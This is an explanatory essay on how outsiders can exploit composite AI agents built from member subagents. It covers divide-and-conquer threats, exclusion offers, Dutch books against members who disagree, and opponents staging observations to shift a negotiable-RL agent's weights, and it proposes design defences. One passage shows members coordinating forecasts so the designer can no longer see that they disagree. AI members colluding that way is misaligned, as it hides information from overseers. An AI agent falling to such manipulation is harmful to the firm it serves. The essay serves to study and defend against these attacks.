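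Rasmusen and colleagues give an example with 100 customers in which the seller needs 90 signatures, earns $10 per customer and has to pay $14 for full compensation. Paying 90 customers at once would cost $1,260, more than the $1,000 the seller would earn. If it first signs 70 customers at $14 each, it can't recover the $980 it has spent. It would then be willing to pay $280 for the last 20 signatures to earn $300 from the 30 customers who haven't signed. The next ten customers therefore can't stop it by refusing, so all the remaining customers will sign for nothing.

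By the same reasoning, the seller doesn't need to make even the first 70 payments. Suppose nine customers have refused, leaving 91. The seller could still afford to pay 70 of them and sign 20 more without paying them. One refusal at the start, when the seller has ten customers to spare, therefore doesn't change the result.

A larger group can cost less to win over because the seller can do without more of its members. With the same profit and compensation, a seller that needs nine signatures out of ten has to pay seven buyers $14 each, or $98, to earn $100. A seller that needs 18 out of 20 pays nothing, even though the required share is the same. Segal and Whinston showed that exclusion by sequential offers becomes free once there are enough buyers. A designer who adds members to a composite agent to make it harder to buy may therefore make it cheaper, if outsiders can approach the members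 separately. Outsiders can also threaten members one after another.

The buyers are still protected if the seller needs all ten signatures, because any one buyer can stop the seller by refusing. Each can therefore hold out for $10.

### Settling with plaintiffs separately

Lawsuits show that a group can be vulnerable even when the opponent isn't trying to exclude anyone. Che and Spier consider plaintiffs who share a fixed cost of going to trial. When one settles, the others have to cover that cost between them, so each settlement weakens the remaining claims.

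Rutkowski and Stremitzer's *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs* illustrates this with two plaintiffs who would each win $3 at trial and split $4 in fees, so each would net $1. A plaintiff who sued alone would pay the full $4 and lose $1. The defendant can offer one plaintiff slightly more than $1 and the other almost nothing. The first accepts because trial would bring only $1. The second then has no credible threat to sue, so the defendant settles claims worth $2 in total for about $1.

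In the general model, let D be the total damages, C the plaintiffs' total trial costs and N the number of plaintiffs. If the offers are ranked from lowest to highest, the i-th plaintiff receives

max(0, D/N − C/i)

The defendant offers the i-th plaintiff what that plaintiff would net at trial if i plaintiffs sued. With the same $6 in damages and $4 in costs, the total settlement falls from $2 for one plaintiff to $1 for two, and towards about $0.38 as the number of plaintiffs grows. Many plaintiffs in a large group receive nothing.

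The two plaintiffs do even worse if the defendant approaches them in turn. The defendant offers the first plaintiff nothing. If the first refuses, the defendant can settle with the second for $1, which leaves the first with a claim not worth pursuing. The first therefore settles for nothing, and the second, now alone, also settles for nothing.

Letting the plaintiffs make the offers doesn't help them either. If neither can afford to sue alone, the defendant can accept one demand and reject the other, so each plaintiff undercuts the other until both ask for nothing. Members of a composite agent that submit separate demands to a supplier could undercut each other in the same way, if a member left out of the deal had no worthwhile alternative.

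Che and Spier identify three ways for plaintiffs to recover the full $2 when the defendant makes its offers simultaneously. The plaintiffs can make a single decision by unanimous vote, refuse discriminatory offers, or pay one another after seeing the offers. The third method, an internal transfer, would also work in the ten-buyer example. The four buyers without an offer stand to lose $40, so they could pay one of the six buyers with offers a dollar to refuse. The seller would have to outbid them, but has only $10 of profit to spare.

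Refusing discriminatory offers is not enough when the defendant approaches the plaintiffs in turn. A typical clause requires the defendant to give the second plaintiff whatever the first accepted. If the first plaintiff refuses an offer of nothing, there is no accepted offer to match, so the defendant can offer the second plaintiff $1. The first plaintiff accepts the offer of nothing because of that possibility. A rule for composite agents therefore has to cover refused offers too. If the defendant also had to offer the $1 to the plaintiff who had just refused, that plaintiff could refuse without being left out.

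When plaintiffs have private information about their damages, coordination can lead to more trials, because coordinated plaintiffs hold out for more. In Che and Spier's two-plaintiff model, their cases go to trial at least as often as those of uncoordinated plaintiffs, and sometimes more often. A composite agent that bargains as one could similarly miss some deals that would have benefited both sides.

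### Most-favoured-nation clauses

Some settlement contracts contain a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause. If the defendant later settles with another plaintiff for more, it has to raise its payments to the early settlers to match. *The Use of Most-Favored-Nation Clauses in Settlement of Litigation* (Spier, 2003) begins with five record companies that sued the music service MP3.com in 2000. Four settled with MFN clauses for a reported $20 million each. Settling with the fifth, Universal, for $50 million would have cost MP3.com an extra $120 million, or $30 million for each of the other four.

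Universal still got its $50 million. The sum was negotiated in the judge's chambers, but the court entered it as a judgment, and the MFN clauses covered only settlements. The other companies argued that it was really a settlement, and lost. MFN clauses did pay out after the tobacco industry settled with Minnesota on favourable terms in 1998. Florida, Texas and Mississippi, which had settled earlier, received a further $4.7 billion between them.

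In Spier's model, the clause mainly benefits the defendant. Without it, plaintiffs expect offers to improve as the trial approaches, so some wait. Because the clause requires any later increase to be paid to everyone who has already settled, the defendant can credibly refuse to improve its terms. More plaintiffs therefore settle early, though possibly on worse terms than without the clause. Plaintiffs tend to gain if claims somewhat stronger than those that settle are more common, and to lose if they are rarer.

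In one of Spier's examples, average damages are 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The clause lowers the first offer by about 5 and the settlement rate from 91% to 83%. It still lowers total legal costs slightly, because 42% of cases no longer wait for a late settlement. If the standard deviation is 5 instead, the clause raises total costs.

One plaintiff may also use the clause against another. Daughety and Reinganum (2004), in *Exploiting Future Settlements*, argue that an early plaintiff can use it to influence the defendant's later negotiations. Similarly, if one member of a composite agent wins such a promise, the seller might become less willing to offer better terms to other members who need them.

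An ordinary MFN clause wouldn't help the four unsigned buyers in the exclusion example, because it protects only those who have signed, and the seller pays all six of them the same $10 each. To work as a defence, the clause would have to entitle every buyer, signed or not, to the best payment made to any of them, in which case the seller would owe $100 in total.

### Common terms for the whole agent

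These results suggest a common-terms rule for composite agents, under which outsiders make offers to the whole agent, on terms open to every member, and the agent gives one answer. If an outsider improves an offer after a refusal, the better terms must also go to the members who refused. The outsider shouldn't be able to limit the offer to the first few members who accept, since paying for the first six signatures would have the same effect as choosing six buyers. Plaintiffs may need a court to enforce such a rule, but the designer of a composite agent can enforce much of it through the interface, by giving outsiders a single channel and letting no member sign alone.

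The rule is easy to evade if it applies only to an offer's wording. Suppose each of the ten members buys supplies for a different site of the same firm. The incumbent offers a rebate of just over $10 to any site that orders at least 1,000 units a month, provided the whole firm signs an exclusive contract. The terms are the same for everyone, but only six sites are large enough to qualify. If the agent decides by majority vote, those six will vote for the contract, and the other four will lose $40.

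Courts have had similar trouble deciding what equal treatment means. Spier describes MFN clauses that apply only to plaintiffs who are "similarly situated". In a price-fixing case over vitamins, one company argued that it should be free to settle for more because its business had suffered unusual damage. Such a claim may be true or may be an attempt to avoid the clause.

The agent therefore has to look at what each member would gain or lose, not just at the terms. In the rebate example, the six large sites roughly break even and the small ones lose $40, so the firm loses about $40 in total. An agent that added up its members' gains and losses would reject the contract. The cut-price seller's offer in the first example was also formally equal, since both members received the same document.

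Requiring every offer to benefit all members equally would be too strict. Suppose a supplier gives the six large sites a $3 discount each because full lorries are cheaper to send, asks for no exclusivity and leaves the small sites' terms unchanged. The firm gains $18 and nobody loses. Refusing this discount because it is unequal would increase the agent's rigidity, the share of beneficial proposals that its decision rule makes it refuse.

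Some useful offers harm a few members. If a contract gives six sites $8 each and costs the other four $5 each, the firm gains $28. The six could pay $4 each into a pool, which would give the other four $6 each. Every site would then be better off, and the supplier would not choose which members received the money. As with John and David's payments, a member that exaggerated its loss could still prevent the deal.

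## Threatening one member while the others watch

Requiring outsiders to offer every member the same terms gives little protection against threats. A supplier can threaten the whole agent with an action that would harm only what one member values. The other members then have to decide whether to help, and their decision depends partly on whether they expect the supplier to threaten them next.

*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models this decision with one attacker and two potential victims. The title alludes to Martin Niemöller's lines about people who stayed silent while the Nazis persecuted one group after another. The model concerns states and political groups, so applying it to composite agents, as the text below does, is inference.

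### Is the bystander next?

Conquering the first victim is worth b₁ to the attacker, and conquering the second is worth b₂. Both values lie between 0 and 1. Only the attacker knows them, but everyone knows that b₁ is at least as large as b₂. The moves come in this order:

1. The attacker decides whether to attack the first victim, at a cost of c.
2. The first victim surrenders or fights. If it fights, the second victim sees this and either joins the fight or stays out.
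3. Unless the victims fought together, the attacker decides whether to attack the second victim, at a further cost of c. The second victim then surrenders or fights alone.

A victim loses ℓ if the attacker conquers it, and pays d if it fights. The attacker wins with probability p₁ against one victim and with a lower probability, p₂, against both together. Che and colleagues assume that

p₂ℓ + d < ℓ < p₁ℓ + d

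so fighting together is better than surrendering, and surrendering is better than fighting alone. For example, let p₂ = 0.3, p₁ = 0.9, d = 0.2 and ℓ = 1. Fighting together then costs each victim 0.5 on average, surrendering costs 1, and fighting alone costs 1.1.

If the second victim knew it was next, it would join the fight, and the first victim would fight because it could count on help. The attacker can therefore divide them only if the second victim, the bystander, is unsure what the attacker wants. Let φ be the probability that the bystander is next, given the attack on the first victim. Staying out costs φℓ on average, so the bystander stays out if

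φ ≤ (p₂ℓ + d) / ℓ

The right-hand side is 0.5 in the example. If φ is below 0.5, the first victim can foresee that no help will come, so it surrenders.

To find φ, suppose b₁ and b₂ are the higher and lower of two independent draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first victim is going to surrender, attacking it pays whenever b₁ is at least c, which has probability 1 − c². Attacking the second victim also pays if both draws are at least c, which has probability (1 − c)². Dividing the second probability by the first gives

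φ = (1 − c) / (1 + c)

This equals 0.5 when c is one third, so the attacker can divide the victims if an attack costs at least that much.

### Why a higher attack cost can make division easier

Attacks are less likely when the attacker would lose a lot by them, and an attack that does happen is weaker evidence that the bystander is next. An attacker who accepts large losses to strike the first victim probably has a special reason for wanting that victim, and is less likely to find the bystander worth the same losses. These losses can be moral or diplomatic as well as material. Che and colleagues suggest that where aggression is almost unthinkable, people more readily explain an attack as an exception.

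The table uses the same numbers as before. An attacker who expects joint resistance attacks only if p₂(b₁ + b₂) is at least 2c.

| Attack cost (c) | Chance the bystander is next if the first victim surrenders (φ) | Bystander's choice | Chance of a first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | Joins | 78% |
| 0.2 | 67% | Joins | 22% |
| 0.3 | 54% | Joins | 0% |
| 0.35 | 48% | Stays out | 88% |
| 0.5 | 33% | Stays out | 75% |
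| 0.8 | 11% | Stays out | 36% |

The attack rate falls to zero as the cost approaches 0.3, then jumps to 89% when the cost reaches one third. The chance that the attacker eventually strikes the bystander also jumps, from zero to 44%.

The jump depends on which equilibrium is played. Above one third, the victims could still treat any attack as the start of a wider campaign and resist together, in which case there would be no attack. That is also an equilibrium, but the table assumes the one the attacker prefers. Che and colleagues also find a jump at the same cost when they select an equilibrium where the victims resist only some of the time.

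*Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence* (Gurantz and Hirsch, 2017) gives a more hopeful account of what an attack reveals. In its model, even a very minor transgression can test whether a challenger will be belligerent later, which makes the defender's threat of war credible. The two models are compatible. An attacker that strikes despite expecting everyone to resist probably wants more than one victim, so a known habit of joint resistance makes each attack more alarming.

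### Reassuring the bystander

An attacker benefits if the first victim looks like a special case. In 1938, Hitler presented his claim to the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia, as a limited grievance about ethnic Germans. Che and colleagues model such rhetoric as a truthful signal that b₁ exceeds b₂ by more than a certain amount. At an attack cost of 0.3, the bystander in the example would normally join and nobody would attack. But if attackers can show that the difference is more than 0.3, φ falls to 33% for those who show it. The bystander then stays out, and the chance of an attack rises from zero to 49%. The first victim can counter this with evidence that the attacker values both targets about equally.

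The assumption of truthfulness matters because a careful bystander would give little weight to a story that any attacker could tell. Che and colleagues argue that such a story can still work on a bystander who wants to believe it. Suppose the bystander can convince itself that the danger is half its true size, and cares as much about this belief as about the real danger. Staying out then feels like a loss of φ + φ/2, while joining feels like a loss of 0.5 + 0.5. The bystander stays out whenever φ is at most two thirds, so the attacker can divide the victims at any cost of 0.2 or more.

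A bystander may also hope that staying out will earn the attacker's goodwill. Che and colleagues compare this to the neutrality of Belgium and the Netherlands, both of which Germany invaded in May 1940. They add that neutrality wasn't irrational, given past experience and the countries' limited options. Their historical cases illustrate the theory but don't test it.

A neutrality treaty gives the bystander some protection but can still make it less safe. Suppose the attacker and the bystander agree to leave each other alone, and either loses 0.1 by breaking the agreement. If the attacker normally loses 0.3 by attacking, it now loses 0.4 by striking the bystander, so φ falls from 54% to 40%. The bystander now loses 0.6 by joining the fight, so it stays out. The first victim then surrenders, and there is a 36% chance that the attacker breaks the treaty and strikes the bystander as well, whereas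 nobody would have attacked without the treaty.

A collective-defence treaty penalises either victim for refusing to help the other. At an attack cost of 0.5, φ is one third and joining costs 0.5, so any penalty above 0.17 makes the bystander join. The chance of an attack then falls from 75% to zero, and neither victim incurs the penalty.

With three victims, the third's promise to protect the second can leave the first exposed. In one of Che and colleagues' examples, the attacker certainly wants the first victim and wants the second with probability 0.6. Each victim loses 0.5 by resisting in a pair and 0.4 by resisting in a group of three. If the third victim wouldn't help the second later, the second expects to lose 0.6 by waiting, so it joins the first now. If the third would help later, the second expects to lose only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by waiting. The second therefore waits and the first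 surrenders, even though the third would have joined the resistance if the second had.

### A threat to one subagent

Suppose the current supplier tells the purchasing agent that it will move the firm's orders to the back of the queue unless the firm gives up its late-delivery penalties. Both the threat and the concession affect only the risk member. To resist, the firm would have to use a more expensive backup supplier, and the bystander, the price member, would have to agree. If the price member refuses, the risk member has little choice but to give up the penalties, and the supplier may return later with a threat to raise the price.

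A supplier known for reliability has a lot to lose by threatening a customer, so the price member may assume that something unusual, such as a shortage of lorries, is behind the threat. The price member might suspect a wider campaign sooner if the supplier had little reputation to lose.

Division works here because the price member counts only its own losses. If the agent adds up both members' losses, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 when they resist together and 1 + φ when they surrender, so the agent resists whenever there is any chance that the price member is next. A payment from the risk member to the price member could have the same effect. When φ is one third, the price member would join the resistance for a payment of at least 0.17, and the risk member would gain from any payment below 0.5. The victims in Che and colleagues' model cannot pay each other.

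### Shared memory, shared training and visible reasoning

A shared memory can give the bystander a record of what the opponent did before. Suppose that in six of eight recorded disputes, the supplier won a concession from one member and then made a demand that affected another. The price member would have good reason to put φ near 75%, even if the supplier claims special circumstances.

But if the opponent can also tell which members resisted, it can punish them. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) reports experiments in which a leader could take money from one person and share some of it with another. The leader failed only if both people paid to resist. Unlike in Che and colleagues' model, the bystander profits from the attack, but the experiments show how an attacker can use its memory of who resisted. Each game lasted eight rounds.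 In nine of the games where the leader kept taking money in most rounds, only the person favoured with a share resisted at first, and in eight of those nine the leader made that person the next victim.

When Cason and Mui kept the leader from telling the players apart, joint resistance in the later rounds rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of resistance and attack whether each player was a group or an individual. A composite agent should therefore remember which outsiders have threatened it, but keep those outsiders from learning which members resisted.

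Shared training may make it easier to repeat an attack. If two members are copies of the same model, a threat that works on one will probably work on the other, so the attacker may spend less on the second attack than on the first. Suppose the attacker spends 0.5 on the first and only 0.2 on the second. In the uniform example, φ then rises from 33% to about 75%, and a bystander who understands this should join. But copies will also tend to believe the same false reassurance, which could leave no member to raise the alarm.

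It is also uncertain whether language models would make these inferences. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests whether language-model agents facing a collective risk respond to its size and to the behaviour of others, or mostly follow fixed defaults. It warns that in a group of copies, an agent that responds to the stakes may play the same way as one that follows a fixed rule. One of its designs puts a model with five scripted partners. A designer could test a composite agent similarly, by replacing the threatened member with a script that fights in some trials and surrenders in others.

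Visible reasoning lets a threatened member see whether the others intend to help. In some of the 2012 experiments, the two people could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. Joint resistance succeeded 48% to 70% of the time when both said they would resist, and at most 4% of the time when the favoured person didn't say they would. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports that successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when people could write freely instead of sending restricted messages.

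An opponent who can also read the reasoning can try different stories and attack once it sees that one has persuaded the bystander to stay out. A firm commitment to join would deter that opponent, so the agent should announce the commitment and keep its deliberations private.

### What a mutual-defence rule costs

A designer could provide that commitment with an internal mutual-defence rule, which requires every member to help resist a threat against any one of them. If the threat really is limited to one of two members, surrender costs them ℓ in total and joint resistance costs 2(p₂ℓ + d). The cost of the rule is therefore

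2(p₂ℓ + d) − ℓ

With the original numbers, the two members together gain nothing by resisting a limited threat. The threatened member is better off by 0.5, but the bystander loses 0.5 in a dispute that didn't concern it. If each member loses 0.3 from fighting instead of 0.2, resisting a limited threat leaves the two 0.2 worse off in total than surrendering. Against an attacker who wants something from both, they lose 1.2 if they resist and 2 if they surrender, so resisting leaves them 0.8 better off. The rule is then worth having if more than one threat in five belongs to a wider campaign.

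A larger group can lose much more by fighting. If all five members of an agent have to fight and each loses 0.2, they lose 1 in total from the fighting alone, as much as the threatened member would lose by surrendering. The agent would lose less by requiring only as many members to fight as the defence needs.

These calculations leave out deterrence, which favours the rule. In the original example, an attacker who knows about the rule has no reason to attack if the cost is above 0.3. But the rule can't deter a supplier that has no choice, such as one that has lost half its lorries and warns of late deliveries. If the agent treats that warning as an attack, the firm may leave a supplier it would be better off keeping. *When to Appease and When to Punish*, which models small attacks that larger ones may follow, treats not responding as the less costly option. It also describes an equilibrium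 that contradicts the common view that appeasement is a sign of weakness.

An opponent could also provoke the agent on purpose. A supplier that wants to escape an unprofitable contract might threaten the risk member so that the rule forces the firm to leave, which would save the supplier the cost of breaking the contract.

The agent can avoid some of these mistakes by checking whether the harm depends on its answer. If the lorries are missing, deliveries will be late whether or not the firm gives up its penalties. If the supplier says deliveries will be on time once the firm agrees, it is making a threat. A supplier could disguise a threat as a warning by leaving out the demand, but it would then be less likely to get the concession.

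## Members who disagree about the facts

A supplier's warning of late deliveries can divide a composite agent even if all its members want the same thing, because they may disagree about how likely the delays are. An outsider can profit from such a disagreement without knowing which member is right.

### Selling both sides of a bet

Suppose a strike might close the port that serves the firm. One member of the purchasing agent puts the probability of a strike at 0.9 and another at 0.3. Each has its own budget. An outsider charges the first member $0.80 for a claim that pays $1 if there is a strike, and charges the second $0.60 for a claim that pays $1 if there isn't.

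| | First member | Second member | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $0.80 | $0.60 | $1.40 |
| Payout if there is a strike | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Payout if there is no strike | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Profit the member expects | $0.10 | $0.10 | |

The outsider collects $1.40 and pays out $1 whatever happens, so the firm loses $0.40. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, nobody can make one against a person whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, given some restrictions on the bets. Both members' beliefs obey those laws here, but an outsider can still make one against the two of them together. *Should we agree?* (2022), which credits Ryder and Gillies, says this is true of any two members who give the same proposition different probabilities.

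Requiring a unanimous vote doesn't protect the firm if each claim affects only its buyer's budget, because both members approve. Their expected gains add up to +$0.20, so the firm would also approve if it used a weighted sum. The agent would notice the problem if it added up the cash in each outcome. With a shared budget, vetoes would also work, since the second member thinks the strike claim is worth $0.30 and would refuse to let the firm pay $0.80 for it.

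An agent can always avoid a Dutch book by refusing to bet, but a purchasing agent can hardly refuse every contract whose value is uncertain. The outsider could also disguise the two claims, for example by presenting one as strike insurance and the other as a higher base price with a rebate for any month without a strike.

### Betting inside the agent first

The members could bet with each other instead. If the first buys a strike claim from the second for $0.60, each expects to gain $0.30 and no money leaves the firm. Selling a strike claim for $0.60 has the same effect as buying a no-strike claim for $0.40. While members can trade at that price, neither will pay the outsider's prices of $0.80 and $0.60. To sell to them, the outsider could charge at most $0.60 for the strike claim and $0.40 for the no-strike claim, which add up to the $1 it must pay out.

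A single small bet isn't enough, because the spread disappears only once the members have bet so much that neither wants to bet more. Suppose each has $10 and values money by its logarithm, so that a dollar matters more to a member who has less. They trade 12.5 claims at $0.60. The first then has $15 after a strike and $2.50 otherwise, while the second has $5 after a strike and $17.50 otherwise. The first still believes a strike is 90% likely, but will pay only $0.60 for another claim because it would have so little money left if it were wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* likewise suggests that bets and insurance might make preference-completing contracts work when members disagree about future offers.

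Members who disagree can also make money from whoever pays for their forecasts. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters for accuracy so that each one, acting alone, expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes Chun and Shachter's finding that, under any such rule, experts who disagree can coordinate their reports to earn more in total whatever happens. Suppose two members forecast the probability of a strike, and the designer pays each 1 minus the squared error of its forecast. Honest reports of 0.9 and 0.3 earn 1.50 in total if there is a strike and 1.10 if there isn't. If both report 0.6, they earn 1.68 or 1.28, a gain of 0.18 either way, and the designer can no longer tell from the reports that they disagree.

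Disagreement that comes from different information can be harder to exploit than it looks. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009), in *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?*, consider three players who start with the same beliefs. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each player's hat is black or white, and each player sees only the other two hats. There is a 3/4 chance that the hats aren't all the same colour, so before looking, the group pays $3 for a ticket worth $4 if they aren't. At least one player will then see two matching hats, put the chance of different colours at 1/2, and seem willing to sell the ticket back for $2, which would guarantee the group a $1 loss.

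But only one player sees a matching pair when the colours differ, whereas all three do when every hat matches. If the outsider picks a willing seller at random, the player picked should raise the chance that the colours differ back to 3/4 and ask for $3. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that a degree of belief isn't the same as the rate at which someone should offer to bet. They also reject the Dutch book in *Bets on hats* (2011), where the players share their goals but decide independently. This reasoning doesn't protect members who know each other's views and still disagree, as in the strike example.

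### Why one average agent won't do

A designer might try to prevent these bets by replacing the members with a single compromise agent that has one set of probabilities and one utility function. In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that this usually fails. Suppose two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree that one particular prize is better than another. If a compromise agent maximises expected utility and follows every strict preference they share, it must have exactly the same preferences as one of them.

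Suppose an agent has two members who both score the worst possible contract at 0 and the best at 1, but the first scores a standard contract at 0.2 and the second scores it at 0.6. A supplier proposes to provide the standard contract if there is a strike and the worst one if there isn't. The first member thinks a strike is 90% likely and values the proposal at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The second thinks it is 30% likely and values the proposal at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Both would rather have a 20% chance of the best contract, which is worth 0.20 to each. If the agent averages their probabilities and their scores, it values the proposal at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so it would give up the 20% chance in exchange for the proposal. An opponent could therefore get the agent to accept a swap that both members oppose.

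Unequal weights don't solve the problem. By Harsanyi's theorem, an agent that follows every shared preference must value each option at a weighted average of the members' values. If λ is the first member's weight, the agent has to value the supplier's proposal at 0.18. But multiplying its averaged probability by its averaged score gives

(0.9λ + 0.3(1 − λ)) × (0.2λ + 0.6(1 − λ)) = 0.18 + 0.24λ(1 − λ)

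If the members differ in both their probabilities and their scores, the two values are equal only when λ is 0 or 1, which puts one member in charge. The extra term comes from multiplying the difference in probabilities by the difference in scores, so it is zero if the members agree on either. A designer could give all members the same forecasts, but an opponent who fooled the forecaster would then fool every member.

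*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a 1991 paper by the same three researchers, lets the value of a prize depend on what happens. It still finds that if the utilities are identifiable, which roughly means they can be separated from the probabilities, a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the principals' beliefs separate. He considers two principals who agree on a machine's policy before it starts work. Each has a model of how the world responds to the machine's actions and what the machine will observe, along with a utility function. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other, when each judges by its own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy meets this condition exactly when, for some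 pair of starting weights, it always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, which add up to one. Pᵢ(o) is the probability, under principal i's initial beliefs, of everything observed so far, given the machine's actions. Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is the utility that principal i now expects. The principals' current weights are therefore proportional to wᵢ × Pᵢ(o).

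Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and on each occasion the first gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3. If the event happens once, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If it happens again, the products are 0.405 and 0.045, and the weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the better forecaster gains more influence over the machine's goals as well as its predictions. In effect, the principals bet their influence over the machine on their forecasts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

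Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is below one third, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is between one third and two thirds, they split the cake, and if it is above two thirds, Alice gets it all.

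Critch notes that a Pareto-optimal policy leaves no further bets that it could settle and both principals would want. By inference, an outsider selling claims in the same currency would find no spread to exploit. The rule also values the supplier's proposal correctly, at 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.18. With equal starting weights, the agent values the standard contract at 0.30 after a strike and 0.55 without one, because the members' weights differ in the two cases. This appears to be how it avoids the impossibility result, since its weights represent both how likely each member's model is and how much that member's wishes count.

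### An experiment on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in a small grid world with two goals. One principal wanted the agent to reach the first goal and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed the ground was slippery, so each move would fail with probability 0.2.

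When moves always succeeded, the agent headed for the second goal, then turned towards the first after eight moves. Each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8, so eight successes multiplied it by about six. In the slippery version, the first move failed. The first principal had given failure a probability of zero, so it lost all its weight and the agent went to the second goal.

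Desai and colleagues also simulated how the losing principal's expectations changed. In the version without slipping, the second principal thought it had a good chance until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The researchers warn that a losing principal may be tempted to end the cooperation. The rule worked as the theorem predicts in these runs, but they provide little evidence about larger problems, and no outsider was trying to influence the agent.

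In the reports that NIPS (2018) published alongside the paper, the referees approved of the idea but criticised its assumptions. One thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else, and that they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Another liked that principals benefit from supplying accurate models, which seemed to remove the incentive to cheat. Critch is less sure and lists honest reporting as an open problem, because a principal might misstate its beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect it.

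### When an opponent supplies the evidence

None of these papers considers an opponent who stages the observations, so what follows is inference. Suppose the price member puts the chance that the cut-price seller will answer a query within the hour at 0.9, and the risk member puts it at 0.3. Reply speed has nothing to do with the quality of the contract, but the agent's policy may still settle a bet between them on it, as with the colour of the cake.

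With equal weights, the cut-price offer's $10 gain and $20 loss score −5, so the agent refuses it. If the seller answers one query promptly, the score becomes

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = +2.5

The agent now accepts, although the seller hasn't improved the offer. After a second prompt reply, the score would be +7. The incumbent's $3 discount, which also fails under equal weights, would now block the sound seller. An opponent could remove all of a member's influence by producing something the member thought impossible.

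The theorem still holds if the members' models treat the opponent as part of the environment. But those models give fixed probabilities for what happens next, based on the state of the world and the machine's actions. A seller who reads the agent's current weights before deciding what to do doesn't fit such a model. Critch also assumes a clear boundary between the machine's inner workings and its environment. He warns that without a better model, principals might unwittingly choose a policy open to extortion.

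The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise them. If the seller privately tells the price member when it will reply, that member may forecast better only because of that tip. Critch suggests that principals could trade information for weight, but the other member would first have to know that the information exists. Critch and Russell leave open what happens when principals can still act after the machine starts work. For example, a price member with its own email account could ask the seller to reply quickly.

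### Whether the members could have foreseen it

A defender of the rule could reply that sensible members would have allowed for all this when they agreed on the policy. If the risk member knows the seller can answer promptly whenever it likes, it should give prompt replies a high probability too. If both members put this probability at 0.9, a prompt reply leaves their weights unchanged.

The risk member doesn't have to be certain that the seller is staging its replies. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance of staging, which would make every reply prompt, and keeps its estimate of 0.3 for a prompt reply if there is no staging. Its probability for one prompt reply is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the price member's weight rises only to 0.58. That weight peaks at about 0.60 after two prompt replies and then falls, because a longer run looks more like staging. The cut-price offer needs a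 weight above two thirds, so it never succeeds. In this example, any suspicion of 35% or more is enough to block the offer.

This is a good reply when the members know which observations an opponent can control. It is weaker when they don't, because an opponent can look for the event they disagree about most and cause it. Pareto-optimality doesn't protect a member who failed to foresee this. It means only that the policy looked good by each member's own beliefs at the start, as did both claims on the strike.

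The designer could instead stop outsiders' behaviour from changing the weights, for example by counting port records but not the seller's replies. The members would still update their forecasts on everything they observed. This restriction rules out some bets that both members would have welcomed. If a baker could choose the colour of the cake, Alice and Bob might tell their robot to ignore the colour, and each would then expect 20 instead of 27.

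## Teams of software agents facing an outside party

Most conclusions so far about composite agents are inferences from theory, history or experiments with people. Researchers have also tested software agents that decide together, sometimes against an outside party and sometimes with a hostile member on the team.

### A team that bargains through a mediator

*Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) describes several software agents that bargain as a single party. In its example, a group of friends, each represented by an agent, buys a trip from a travel agency. The friends all want a low price and a good hotel, but they disagree about which matters more. A mediator that the team trusts carries every message, so the opponent doesn't know it is facing a team.

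The two sides take turns making offers until one accepts or runs out of time. Each member has an aspiration level, which is the utility it currently insists on. This level starts high and, as the team's deadline approaches, falls towards the lowest utility the member would accept. When an offer arrives, the mediator shows it to every member and holds a private vote. A member votes yes if the offer gives it at least the utility it would insist on in the next round, and the team accepts only if everyone votes yes.

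The team builds its own offer one term at a time. For each term, the mediator asks the remaining members what value they need and adopts the most demanding answer. Members drop out once they reach their aspiration level. If no remaining member cares about a term, the mediator sets it to suit the opponent.

In one of the paper's examples, three buyers negotiate over price, quality and payment date, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They all prefer a low price, high quality and late payment.

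| Buyer | Weight on price | Weight on quality | Weight on payment date | Utility needed now | Utility needed next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
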